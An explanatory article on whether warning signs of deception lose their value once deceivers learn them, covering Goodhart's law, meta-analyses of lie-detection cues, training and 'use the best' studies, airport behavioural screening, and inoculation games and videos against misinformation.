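# Do warning signs of deception still work once deceivers know them?

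## What is a warning sign of deception, and how can it stop working?

A warning sign of deception is an observable feature of a message or a speaker that people take as evidence of deception. Traditional examples are averted eyes and a story that changes from one telling to the next. Research papers usually call these signs "cues". Psychologists study them largely to help police officers and other interviewers. Health services, universities and governments publish lists of them to protect the public from false claims online.

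Brown University Health's *How to Identify Nutrition Misinformation and Pseudoscience*, by the dietitian Meagan Coon, is a typical list. Its eleven red flags include:

- speaking in absolutes, as when a seller presents a programme as proven or as the only way to reach a result
- fear mongering, such as calling a food "toxic" without any supporting information
- claims that sound too good to be true
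- a lack of cited sources
- appeals to distrust whatever credentialed experts accept

Other publishers give similar advice. *A free gift for you* (Those Nerdy Girls, 2026), a newsletter guide from October, tells readers to ask whether an article names its sources or only writes "experts say", and reminds them that fear isn't evidence. *Telling Fact From Fiction With Online Misinformation* (Mbuqe, 2026) reports the view of Jason Davis, a research professor at Syracuse University, that emotional manipulation, urgency and a lack of credible sourcing are the clearest red flags. Anyone can learn these lists in ten minutes, including people who write false messages for a living.

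Many guides also list signs of honesty, which are features more common in truthful accounts. Their absence counts against the speaker. Brown University Health's "green flags" include credentials, citations that a reader can look up, and cautious wording such as "may" or "some studies have shown". According to Mayo Clinic's *Can you spot a fake health article?*, trustworthy articles use calm, respectful language, and reliable web addresses often end in .org or .edu. Go Ask Alice!, a health advice site at Columbia University, lists references and review dates as green flags and their absence as a red flag.

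Not all false information is deception. A friend can recommend a useless remedy in good faith, and Gradient Institute's *The Everyday Guide to Using AI Safely* warns that AI can sound confident when it is wrong about facts and sources, which requires no intention to mislead. Unlike someone who is sincerely mistaken, a strategic deceiver has a reason to study a list of red flags and rewrite the message to get past it. A strategic deceiver is one who chooses words and behaviour based on what the audience is watching for.

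### Measuring a sign

Careful guides treat a warning sign as evidence rather than proof. ScienceUpFirst, a science communication project, advises readers to look deeper when they see one red flag and to grow more suspicious as they find more. This advice makes sense only if red flags are more common in bad content than in good. A sign's validity is how strongly it is actually associated with lying or truth-telling, whatever people believe about it.

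Researchers often express validity as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores in a group spread around their average. Suppose truthful accounts contain 50 details on average, invented accounts contain 40, and the standard deviation in each group is 20. Then d is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5. A d of 0 means the averages are the same. At 0.5, the groups still overlap heavily, so many liars give more detail than many honest people.

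Another common measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen truth as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the judge tends to rate lies as more truthful than truths. If the detail counts in the example above follow two bell curves of equal width, a judge who only counts details will reach an AUC of about 0.64.

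Both numbers describe groups, but a reader or interviewer has to judge a single case. Vrij, Fisher and Leal (2022) point out in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* that how much a person says also depends on their personality, the event, how long ago it happened and how the interviewer asks. So nobody can name a number of details below which a speaker is lying.

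A good score at catching lies can also mislead. Suppose a course makes its students doubt every message a little more, whether true or false. They will catch more lies but also reject more truths. This is general suspicion, which papers call response bias. The course has not improved discrimination, which is the ability to tell lies from truths. An experiment that shows people only false messages cannot distinguish greater suspicion from better discrimination. The AUC distinguishes them because it depends only on how a judge ranks the messages, and marking every message down by the same amount leaves that ranking unchanged.

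### Goodhart's law

These measurements describe how deceivers behaved when someone collected the data. According to Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value once people act to influence it, so the numbers may not hold afterwards.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist, was Chief Adviser to the Bank of England (McIntyre, 2000). At a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia, he discussed the new policy of steering an economy by setting targets for the quantity of money. He suggested that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In monetary policy, this happens because financial institutions can easily devise a new kind of asset when a central bank restricts an existing one. Goodhart called the comment a "throwaway remark", according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid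 cock-ups*.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She was writing about audits and examination results in British universities and building on earlier work by Keith Hoskin. Deceivers might, for example, use more emotional language than honest people do. If readers decide what to believe by looking for that language, writing without it becomes a target for deceivers.

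Measures fail for several reasons, though, many of which involve no opponent. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but cannot observe it directly, and so accepts whatever scores above a threshold on a substitute measure. Similarly, a reader who wants to believe honest messages cannot observe honesty directly, so the reader might use calmness of tone as a substitute and believe any message that is calm enough.

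In Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, "regressional" failure happens because the substitute is imperfect, so selecting for it also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will be good on average, but not as good as their height suggests. Similarly, the calmest message in a pile is calm partly because of the writer's temperament. "Extremal" failure happens when selection pushes into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle. "Causal" failure results from the regulator's own intervention. If a website began to require a citation under every post, citations there would stop separating careful writers from careless ones, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

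"Adversarial" failure is the case that matters for lying. In this case, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's makes the measure stop working. In the version closest to deception, the agent knows what the regulator measures and acts on that knowledge. Manheim and Garrabrant note that such an agent can use any of the other mechanisms, for instance by making ordinary noise worse or by setting the measure directly.

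A reader can correct for accidental failure with better statistics. *Embedded Agency* says that for the regressional kind one can "just use Bayes", meaning that a reader who knows how noisy the sign is can discount it by the right amount. Against an opponent, that correction relies on figures the opponent can change. A large and careful study of liars who did not know what the researchers were counting will accurately measure the sign's validity for liars of that sort, but the sign may not catch liars who have read the study.

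### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much less useful a warning sign can become. Suppose that out of 1,000 messages, 200 are deceptive and 800 are honest, and that emotional language appears in 60% of the deceptive messages and 30% of the honest ones. The deceivers then learn about the sign and use emotional language in only 10% of their deceptive messages, while honest writers continue as before.

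| Messages per 1,000 | Deceptive | Honest | Chance that such a message is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: emotional | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Before: not emotional | 80 | 560 | 12.5% |
| After: emotional | 20 | 240 | 7.7% |
| After: not emotional | 180 | 560 | 24% |

Before the change, the sign is weak but useful. Without any information about a message, a reader should put the chance of deception at 20%. Emotional language raises that to 33% (120 out of 360), and its absence lowers it to 12.5% (80 out of 640). After the change, the pattern reverses, with only 7.7% of emotional messages deceptive compared with 24% of unemotional ones. A reader who keeps the old rule therefore places more trust in the messages that are more likely to be deceptive. The sign's AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.40, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

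The reader may not notice the change. Emotional messages have dropped from 360 to 260 per 1,000, and someone who used that number to measure deception would conclude that deception had become less common. Honest people who write with feeling, perhaps because their child is ill or their savings are gone, attract as much suspicion as before, but by suspecting emotional messages the reader now catches 20 deceptive ones per 1,000 instead of 120.

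The sign stops working when deceivers use emotional language 30% of the time, the same rate as honest writers. The chance of deception is then 20% whether or not a message is emotional. If deceivers use it less often than that, emotional messages are more likely to be honest than unemotional ones. A reader with up-to-date figures could then start trusting emotional messages, but that would give deceivers a reason to use emotional language again. As long as deceivers can add or remove it freely, neither side can gain from the sign for long.

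A higher score on a measure can also come to indicate less of the goal when no opponent is manipulating it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the sum of the true goal and a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal (bell-curve) distribution, the damage is mild. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then higher scores among the top-scoring cases are associated with *lower* values of the goal, which the paper calls the strong form of Goodhart's law. This reversal arises from chance and is confined to the top scores, whereas the reversal in the worked example covers every message because the deceivers chose it.

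Suppose a reader rejects every emotional message and believes the rest. Before the deceivers adapt, this reader judges 680 of the 1,000 messages correctly, rejecting 120 lies and believing 560 truths. A reader who believes everything judges 800 correctly, because only one message in five is a lie. When most messages are honest, believing all of them is hard to beat for accuracy. Vrij and colleagues make the same point about daily life, where assuming that people are truthful usually succeeds. A warning sign is worth using when missing a lie does much more harm than doubting a truth, or when the reader responds to it with a quick check instead of a rejection.

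### Avoiding and faking

The deceivers in the example avoided a warning sign by leaving something out. A strategic deceiver can also fake a sign of honesty by adding something, such as a citation, a modest "some studies suggest" or a convincing amount of detail. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) includes a rough counterpart to these two moves, "input spoofing and filtering", among the failures it catalogues in systems with several agents.

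A deceiver may need to hide signs of lying or supply signs of honesty, depending on what the audience looks for. Vrij and colleagues observe that most nonverbal signs are things that liars are supposed to do more often, such as fidgeting or looking away, and a liar who believes this will try to sit still. Most verbal signs are things that truth-tellers do more often. For example, Criteria-Based Content Analysis is a checklist of 19 features that psychologists expect more often in truthful accounts than in invented ones. A liar facing a judge who uses this checklist gains little by holding back and has to supply the missing features.

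Vrij and colleagues use the word "countermeasures" for the adjustments a liar makes after learning how a lie detection tool works. The total amount of detail in an account appears to be the most diagnostic verbal sign of honesty available, but they expect it to be easy to fake, because a liar only has to provide details and liars "are surely capable of doing just that". They are more hopeful about details that an investigator could check, such as the name of a companion, which are riskier to fake because a check could expose the lie.

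Deceivers who know the public advice can remove warning signs or fake signs of honesty, and sometimes one edit does both. Deleting alarming adjectives, for example, removes a warning sign and leaves calm language, which is a sign of honesty. But a writer who wants to avoid the warning sign of citing nothing must find or invent something to cite. ScienceUpFirst also counts it as a red flag when the cited sources do not support the claim, but readers can discover this only by opening the sources, not from the surface of the message. Some deceivers already fake authority. The Conversation's *Why bad health information can seem so convincing* (2026) describes AI-generated "doctors" on social media that imitate the appearance and language of medicine while giving viewers no reliable way to check who made them or what qualifications their makers have.

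The arithmetic above assumed that deceivers could go from 60% to 10% without losing anything, which may be too generous to them. Perhaps they use emotional language because it works. Government of Canada's *Online disinformation* explains that shock, anger, fear and laughter all make people more likely to share content, and City of Bridgeport, in advice drawn from research on the techniques of misinformation, warns that strong emotions lead people to react without thinking. If so, a deceiver who drops the emotion gets past wary readers, but fewer people share the duller message. The warning sign has then done some good, even though nobody will catch a lie with it again. Or the deceiver may find another way to persuade and lose nothing. Similarly, a liar who knows which details an interviewer wants may or may not be able to invent them fast enough. Goodhart's law can't settle these questions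 without evidence about whether real deceivers can avoid the warning signs and fake the signs of honesty once they know them, and what they lose by doing so.

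## How reliable are the signs of lying, and does training in them help?

A deceiver who learns about a warning sign can remove only the value it had, so we should first look at how useful the sign is against liars who make no effort to avoid it. Psychologists have been pooling measurements of such liars since at least 1981. In a typical experiment, they ask some people to lie and others to tell the truth, perhaps about what they did in the past half hour, and then count how often each group looks away, hesitates or mentions a detail. Most of these liars don't know what the researchers will count.

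### How weak the signs are

The best-known summary of research on the signs of lying is DePaulo and colleagues' (2003) meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies), which covered 158 signs across 120 samples. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) report in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* that nearly 75% of the signs had no relationship with lying. For 88 of the signs, the median difference between liars and truth-tellers was small (d = 0.10). Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, translate this into a 96% overlap between the two groups.

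Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, lists the signs from this meta-analysis that at least ten studies had measured. Here is a selection:

| Sign | Studies | d | In lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of details | 24 | 0.30 | fewer |
| Uncertainty in words and voice | 10 | 0.30 | more |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | 0.27 | more |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | 0.21 | higher |
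| Fidgeting | 14 | 0.16 | more |
| Shifts of posture | 29 | 0.05 | no reliable difference |
| Length of answer | 49 | 0.03 | no reliable difference |
| Eye contact | 32 | 0.01 | no reliable difference |
| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | no difference |

Liars talk for about as long as honest people, then, but put slightly less into it.

Even the sign at the top of this table helps a judge only a little. Suppose half of all statements are lies, and the detail counts for lies and true statements follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.30 standard deviations apart. A judge who counts every detail correctly and uses the best possible cut-off will be right 56% of the time. For a sign with a d of 0.10, the figure is 52%.

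Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the judgements of 24,483 people and found that they told lies from truths with an average accuracy of about 54%, where guessing would give 50%. Professionals who deal with liars in their work also did poorly.

Combining weak signs should help, but less than it would if the signs were independent, because, as Levine points out, they tend to occur together. Five independent signs with a d of 0.30 each would bring the ideal judge up to 63% accuracy. But if a nervous speaker fidgets, hesitates and talks in a higher voice, a judge who has noticed the fidgeting learns less from the other two signs.

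### What people believe about liars

People could also be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs. The Global Deception Research Team, an international group of researchers, asked 2,320 people in 58 countries about the signs of lying. The most common answer was averted gaze, which 64% mentioned (Bogaard, Meijer and colleagues, 2016, *Strong, but Wrong*). But eye contact hardly differs between liars and truth-tellers (d = 0.01).

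Experience does not seem to correct this. Bogaard and colleagues asked 104 students and 95 Dutch police officers, all detectives or interrogators, to name good signs of lying. Of the students, 52% named averted gaze, as did 23% of the officers. The officers' lower figure may not mean that they knew better, since another 27% of them wrote only that they watched a person's behaviour, without saying which kind. Both groups did better when asked about the content of what people say.

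People are still confused about verbal signs, though. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer asked 246 participants about 17 of them. About 35% thought liars give less detail, 37% thought they give more, and 27% saw no difference. About 60% believed liars correct themselves more often ("it was two o'clock, no, four"), although research suggests they do so less often. Participants who knew more of the correct answers rated true statements as very slightly more credible, with a correlation of 0.14 (1 would be a perfect match). For false statements, the correlation was 0.01. When participants had to judge statements simply as true or false, neither link was statistically significant.

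If the signs of lying were strong, knowing them should have made more of a difference. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond reached a similar view in a 2011 meta-analysis, which compared the signs that sway people's judgements with those that actually accompany lies. They found that people rely on the better signs more than their stated beliefs suggest, and make mistakes mainly because liars and truth-tellers behave so much alike. If so, correcting someone's belief about eye contact will do little good, because the other signs are weak too.

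### Are even these figures too high?

Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argues that the published figures exaggerate how well the signs work because the studies are small, there are few studies per sign, and positive results are more likely to be published. If a researcher compares 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers, the two groups must differ by a d of at least 0.64 for the result to be statistically significant. If the true d is 0.10, a few samples will still pass that threshold by chance, and every one of them will overstate the sign at least sixfold. When journals prefer significant results, readers mostly see those samples. Luke simulated research literatures under such conditions and found that, with only a slight publication bias, the published results could look much like the existing ones even if no sign worked at all.

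The history of individual signs fits Levine's argument. He compares meta-analyses from different years and finds that effect sizes shrink as evidence accumulates. Vocal pitch had an effect size (d) of 2.26 in 1981, which would have made it an excellent lie detector, but 0.21 in 2003 and 0.18 a few years later. The effect size for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39. In the 2003 meta-analysis, the signs that researchers had studied most often also tended to have the smallest effects.

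Individual experiments nevertheless keep finding strong signs. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, combined 144 statistical predictions from 125 research reports. Using all the signs measured in a study, they could correctly classify about 68% of that study's statements as lies or truths. Most of this accuracy came from the single best sign in each study, which had an average strength equivalent to a d of 0.95. No sign comes near that figure when researchers average its strength over many studies.

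Levine's explanation is overfitting, in which a formula fits chance patterns in one set of data and then fails on the next. A study that measures ten independent, worthless signs has a 40% chance of finding at least one that looks significant. If the researcher then tests that sign's accuracy on the same liars and truth-tellers, the result will overstate how well it works. The remedy is to test the formula on new people, which deception researchers seldom do.

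Leanne ten Brinke, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, found that a combination of raised eyebrows, smiles, fewer words and tentative language could predict truthfulness with 90% accuracy in people making high-stakes appeals. She later tested these signs on new cases, but they did not carry over, according to UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think*.

Levine goes further than Luke. He believes that signs are often real but specific to a speaker and an occasion, so the same behaviour can accompany lies in one study and truths in the next. In one of his own experiments, from 2005, three of four supposedly valid signs were more common in the truths than in the lies. However, that experiment used only two speakers, who differed from each other far more than their lies differed from their truths. With so few speakers, an odd result is weak evidence about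 liars in general. An average over many studies can also hide a sign that works well in one kind of situation and badly elsewhere. The d of 0.30 for detail is such an average, and the results behind it varied significantly from study to study.

### The case for listening to content

Researchers who study verbal content think that the pessimism mostly applies to body language. They mainly use two checklists, Criteria-Based Content Analysis and Reality Monitoring. The second assumes that memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than imagined ones do. Both average around 70% accuracy in reviews, according to *Strong, but Wrong*. Levine dismisses methods in which judges rate something other than honesty, such as how hard a speaker seems to be thinking. In *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection*, Sporer and Ulatowska (2021) reply that his dismissal may rest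 on limited evidence, and they expect judges to do better when the questions direct them to content.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. On his website, Levine calls the number of details probably the best documented sign, and he recommends lie detection based on content and active questioning. But he denies that anyone can use a small average difference to tell whether a particular person is lying.

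The 70% figure is also probably too high. Sporer and Ulatowska themselves warn against comparing human judges with statistical classifications that nobody has tested on new data, because these will look too accurate for the reason Levine gives. Newer verbal signs may have a similar problem. One is "complications", events in a story that make things harder for the teller, such as a missed train. Vrij et al. (2021) found 18 samples that measured them. But someone has to judge what counts as a complication in each statement, and *Reproducibility in lie detection research* (2025) cautions that such coding leaves room for choices that can produce false positives.

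In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) question whether written text contains usable signs of lying. They suspected that computer programs that appeared to detect lies had instead learned patterns created by the way researchers collected the texts. For example, if the honest hotel reviews in a collection come from a website and the false ones from people paid to write them, a program can separate the two by differences unrelated to honesty.

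To avoid this, the researchers asked people to write arguments in favour of given statements and to report what they believed. An argument counted as deceptive if it went against the writer's belief, whether or not the statement was true. For example, someone who thinks the Sun goes round the Earth, but argues the opposite to seem educated, is deceiving readers with a correct statement. The researchers built three collections of arguments, two in German and one in English. Because writing an argument can change the writer's mind, participants in the later two collections reported their beliefs both before and after writing.

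The linguistic signs that earlier papers recommend, such as fewer first-person pronouns, more negative emotion and vaguer wording, had negligible correlations with deception in all three collections. In other English collections, some signs correlated significantly but weakly with deception, and these signs differed from one collection to another. Language models and simpler programs that had done well on older collections performed near chance on the new ones. The language models tended to classify nearly everything as truthful, apparently because they classified by factual accuracy rather than honesty, and larger models had the same tendency.

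This is strong evidence against word-counting as a general lie detector, but weaker evidence about detail in accounts of personal experience. Someone who argues for a claim they reject doesn't have to invent people and places, and can use the same facts as a sincere writer. The verbal signs with the best support come from statements about events, where only the honest speaker has a memory to draw on. Much of the false content that people meet online is more like an argument than an account of events, so word-counting's failure matters for anyone who hopes to turn these signs into advice for readers.

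### What training achieves

*Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies that compared trained people with an untrained control group. Training improved accuracy by g = 0.33, where g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. In the 11 studies that allowed separate figures, the gain was 0.42 for lies and 0.06 for truths.

Accuracy on truths did not change. It would have fallen if training had only made people more suspicious, and risen if training had only made them better at telling lies from truths. Training probably made people slightly better at discrimination but also readier to say "lie", and the two effects cancelled out on truths. In the same meta-analysis, training that directed people towards signs of truth improved only their accuracy on truths, which supports this reading. The benefit seems to depend partly on whether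 the training makes people think of lies or of truths.

Whether training is worthwhile depends on how common lies are. In figures Levine reports, training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% and lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 statements were lies, a trained judge would catch three more lies than before and wrongly reject 19 more truths.

Some of the gain from training may not come from the signs. In their 2005 experiments, Levine and his colleagues included a placebo, a course in signs that have no connection with lying. In the one version where real training worked, untrained judges got 50% right, placebo-trained judges 56% and properly trained judges 58%. Even there, it worked only because the researchers had first examined the test recordings and taught the signs that happened to be in them. Both courses made people call more statements lies.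 Perhaps any course makes people pay closer attention, in which case a comparison with untrained people overstates how much the signs help.

Hauch and colleagues found larger gains from training in verbal content than from training in body language, tone of voice, or several channels at once, where the gains were small. This agrees with the evidence on the signs themselves.

### Judging only the detail

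Verschuere and colleagues told people to ignore everything except one good sign, rather than giving them a long course. They call this approach "use the best". In most of their nine studies the sign was detailedness, meaning how much detail an account gives about people, places, times, actions and objects. Some judges rated verifiable details instead, such as a card payment or a named witness.

| Study | Judges and material | With one good sign | Comparison |
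|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 students, written alibis in Dutch | d = 0.89 (verifiable detail) | free judgement: d = 0.10 |
| 2 and 3 | 338 people online, the same alibis | d = 1.11 (detailedness), 1.05 (verifiable detail) | free judgement: d = 0.06 |
| 4 | 192 people online, German interview transcripts | d = 0.75 | free judgement: d = 0.01 |
| 5 | 150 people online, the Dutch alibis | d = 0.97 when told that the aim was to catch lies | d = 1.02 when not told |
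| 6 | 4 interviewers, 44 live interviews | 79% correct | none |
| 7 | 171 people, 12 videos from Study 6 | d = 1.73 | averted gaze: d = 0.21 |
| 8 | 99 people, transcripts from Study 6 | 58.9% correct | four signs: 54.3% |
| 9 | 382 people, shortened transcripts from Study 6 | 66.4% correct | four signs: 59.1% |

The d values measure how consistently the judges gave truths a higher average rating than lies. A small difference can be very consistent, so these values can't be compared directly with the much smaller 0.30 for detail in the older meta-analysis. The accuracy figures are a better guide. In Studies 2 and 3, Verschuere and colleagues averaged all the ratings of each statement and chose a cut-off from one study to classify the statements in the other. This method classified 65% to 70% of statements correctly when judges used one sign and 50% to 52% when they judged freely. The AUC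 was 0.71 to 0.75 with one sign and 0.53 to 0.61 with free judgement. Averaging many judges' ratings smooths out individual mistakes, so a person working alone should expect to do somewhat worse.

People judging freely failed to tell lies from truths even though the experimenters offered money for accuracy. In Study 5, knowing that they were looking for lies made almost no difference to judges who rated detail, despite the worry that they would fall back on their stereotypes. In Study 7, judges who rated averted gaze could barely tell lies from truths in the same videos, which ruled out the possibility that rating any single sign would work.

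The live interviews in Study 6 are the closest to practical use. The researchers sent 21 students to find a key, steal an exam from a mail box and drop it in another building. Another 23 walked around campus looking for a place to study. When the students returned, the researchers told them all that they were suspects and gave them ten minutes to prepare. The thieves also received a description of the innocent errand so they could build a realistic lie. The researchers warned all the students that someone would check whether their statements were verifiable, and promised course credit for a credible account.

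An interviewer who did not know which students were guilty then asked for as much detail as possible, encouraged the student to talk for ten minutes, and scored the account from 0 to 10. A score of six or more counted as truthful. This rule correctly classified 91% of the honest students and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall. That is the highest accuracy in the series, but it is also the least certain result, because it comes from 44 people and there was no comparison with interviewers who judged without the rule.

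The nine studies are also not fully independent, because they drew on only three sets of statements. Four studies used the same 64 Dutch alibis, and the last three reused interviews from Study 6. The third set was the German transcripts. All the statements came from students describing short tasks on or near a campus. In each set, the honest students had just done something, remembered it well, and had no reason to hold back. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrated their method only for accounts of past events by truth-tellers willing and able to give details. They expect other signs to work better for things like fake news.

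The claim that one sign beats several has since weakened. In Studies 8 and 9, some judges rated detailedness alone, and others rated it with three other signs, including emotion and unexpected complications. The judges who used one sign did better in both studies. But in Study 9, only they had a rule for turning their rating into a verdict, the cut-off of six.

Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, separated the effects of the single sign and the cut-off in a new experiment with 549 people. Judges were right 67% of the time with one sign and the cut-off, 64.2% with four signs, and 62.4% with one sign and no cut-off. Zickfeld and Elbæk count this as a successful replication of Study 9 and a failed one of Study 8. The success is modest, because the advantage shrank from seven percentage points to less than three and the data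 hardly favour a real difference over none. It seems that much of the benefit came from having a clear rule for reaching a verdict. Still, every group rated detail, and every group scored over 62%, well above the usual 54%.

Detail is the best candidate for a sign that works, at least for recent events and when judges stick to it. But liars can add detail, and Verschuere and colleagues expected those with more at stake to do so. The students in Study 6 knew that their account had to be credible and that someone might check it, but nobody told them that what happened to them depended on a score for detail. Later sections describe experiments in which liars did learn what the judges were looking for, and one in which language models rewrote the lies.

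### Ninety-two signs at the airport

While psychologists were finding that most signs of lying barely work, the US government built a security programme on such signs. Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques began after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Verschuere and colleagues note that it trained airport staff to watch passengers for 92 signs and cost about 900 million dollars.

Any such method is hard to use in airport security, which Sporer and Ulatowska give as an example of a setting where so few people lie that most alarms will be false. Even if staff matched the 79% accuracy of the live interviews, then among a million passengers, ten of them dangerous, they would stop about seven of the ten and some 90,000 innocent people. Sporer and Ulatowska conclude that methods like this can serve only as a first screen before a more thorough investigation.

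There is no reason to think watching passengers comes close to that accuracy. Levine describes a randomised experiment that Ormerod and Dando (2014) ran at international airports, using mock passengers who had something to hide. Security agents trained for two weeks, either in spotting suspicious signs or in a method of questioning passengers and listening to their answers. The agents who looked for signs caught 3% of the mock passengers, while those who asked questions caught about two-thirds.

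The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, came to a similar view of the American programme. In 2013 it reported that the available evidence did not support using behavioural signs to identify people who might threaten aviation. It recommended that the Transportation Security Administration, which ran the programme, limit further funding. The agency later cut its list to 36 signs. In 2017 the auditors examined the agency's sources for the shorter list and found valid evidence for eight of the signs and none for the other 28.

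## Do the warning signs taught against misinformation single out false messages?

Someone reading a post online can't question its author, and many posts contain no first-hand account whose details a reader could weigh. Educators therefore teach people to recognise persuasion techniques, such as fear mongering and scapegoating. Most of the large experiments on this teaching concern inoculation, which exposes people to weakened examples of manipulation to help them resist it. These experiments test whether people can learn to spot a technique, but provide much less evidence on whether false messages use it more than true ones do.

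### How inoculation works

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation after the Korean War, when 21 American prisoners chose to go to China instead of returning home and many Americans feared brainwashing. The philosopher Dan Williams tells this history in Boston Review. Like a vaccine, McGuire's remedy would expose people to a weak attack on one of their beliefs so they could practise resisting it before they met a strong one.

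This protects one belief at a time. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, applied the idea to techniques instead, because the same tricks recur in false messages on many subjects. A teacher can also explain a trick without first settling who is right about vaccines or elections.

*Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation* (Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2019) describes *Bad News*, a browser game in which players act as producers of fake news. They learn six techniques: polarising an audience, stirring up emotions, spreading conspiracy theories, trolling, deflecting blame and impersonating others through fake accounts. The examples are deliberately silly to weaken them, as a virus is weakened for a vaccine.

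The researchers and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, later made five 90-second videos, each on one technique. According to Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains the trick and what is wrong with it, and then shows it in a harmless, funny example. CREST's *A psychological vaccine against misinformation* uses *Star Wars* to illustrate a false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. Anakin Skywalker tells his old teacher that anyone who is not with him is his enemy.

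### What the trials found

In a typical trial of *Bad News*, people rate simulated tweets, play the game and then rate tweets again. Melisa Basol and colleagues ran one in 2020 with 198 people, who played either *Bad News* or Tetris. Belief in false tweets fell further among the *Bad News* players (d = 0.60). Participants also rated three true tweets, but the published analysis left out those ratings.

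Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the videos more rigorously. In six randomised trials, they showed 6,464 Americans either an inoculation video or a video about freezer burn, then asked each person to rate ten invented social media posts. For every post that used a manipulation technique, the researchers had written a neutral post of similar content and length, and each participant saw one of the two at random. The effect sizes below measure how much the videos widened the gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, so viewers who simply doubted every post more would not have produced them.

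| Technique in the video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | d = 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
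| Attacks on the person | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People became clearly better at naming a trick. The effect on trust was usually about half as large or less, and the effect on sharing was smaller still.

The team then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, some of these viewers saw a single headline and a question asking which technique, if any, it contained. The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half of them from similar users who had not seen a video. The videos raised recognition of the techniques by about 5%. Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two percentages, was 0.09. An h of 0.2 is conventionally considered small, and the researchers had decided beforehand that 0.10 was the smallest effect of interest. For the video about emotional language, h was 0.05.

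Every headline in the YouTube test contained a technique, so people who had simply become more inclined to answer "emotional language" would also have scored better. The question also did not concern truth. "Emotional language" was the correct answer for a headline saying that what an airline had done for its passengers "will make you tear up", though the story could easily have been true.

van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, found a much larger effect on Instagram. They advertised a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to British users aged 18 to 34, and later asked 806 people to identify the technique in a made-up headline. Of those who had watched the video, 60% answered correctly, compared with 38% of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%.

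This result is hard to interpret. Instagram allowed only one headline and two possible answers, so the experiment could not measure discrimination. Only about 1% of the users the researchers approached answered the poll. The treatment group consisted of people who had watched at least half of the video, who may have cared more about the subject to begin with.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

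In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19, using the AUC and a separate measure of suspicion. They argued that the game researchers had mistaken general suspicion for the ability to tell true news from fake.

A reanalysis of Basol's trial put the three true tweets back in. The AUC, which measures how well people tell true tweets from false ones, rose after the game from 0.73 to 0.75 among people who played *Bad News* and from 0.70 to 0.71 among those who played Tetris. Neither change was statistically significant. But the *Bad News* players, unlike the Tetris players, became more suspicious of both true and false tweets.

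The pooled results were similar. The AUC improved by d = 0.17 in the eight experiments with an inoculation game and by 0.09 in the five where people played Tetris or did nothing. The difference of 0.08 could easily have arisen by chance. Suspicion increased by 0.57 with the inoculation games and by 0.16 without them, a statistically significant difference of 0.41.

The first study of *Bad News* seemed to show that the game affected only false news, but everyone had already heard the news in its two true tweets, which said that Donald Trump wanted to build a wall on the Mexican border and that Brexit would happen in 2019. These tweets got the highest possible rating 60% of the time. The false tweets were about obscure matters, such as a salary dispute delaying *Game of Thrones*. A game that made people doubt whatever they weren't sure about would have lowered belief in only the false tweets.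 In Basol's study, the true tweets were as obscure as the false ones, and the game made people more suspicious of both.

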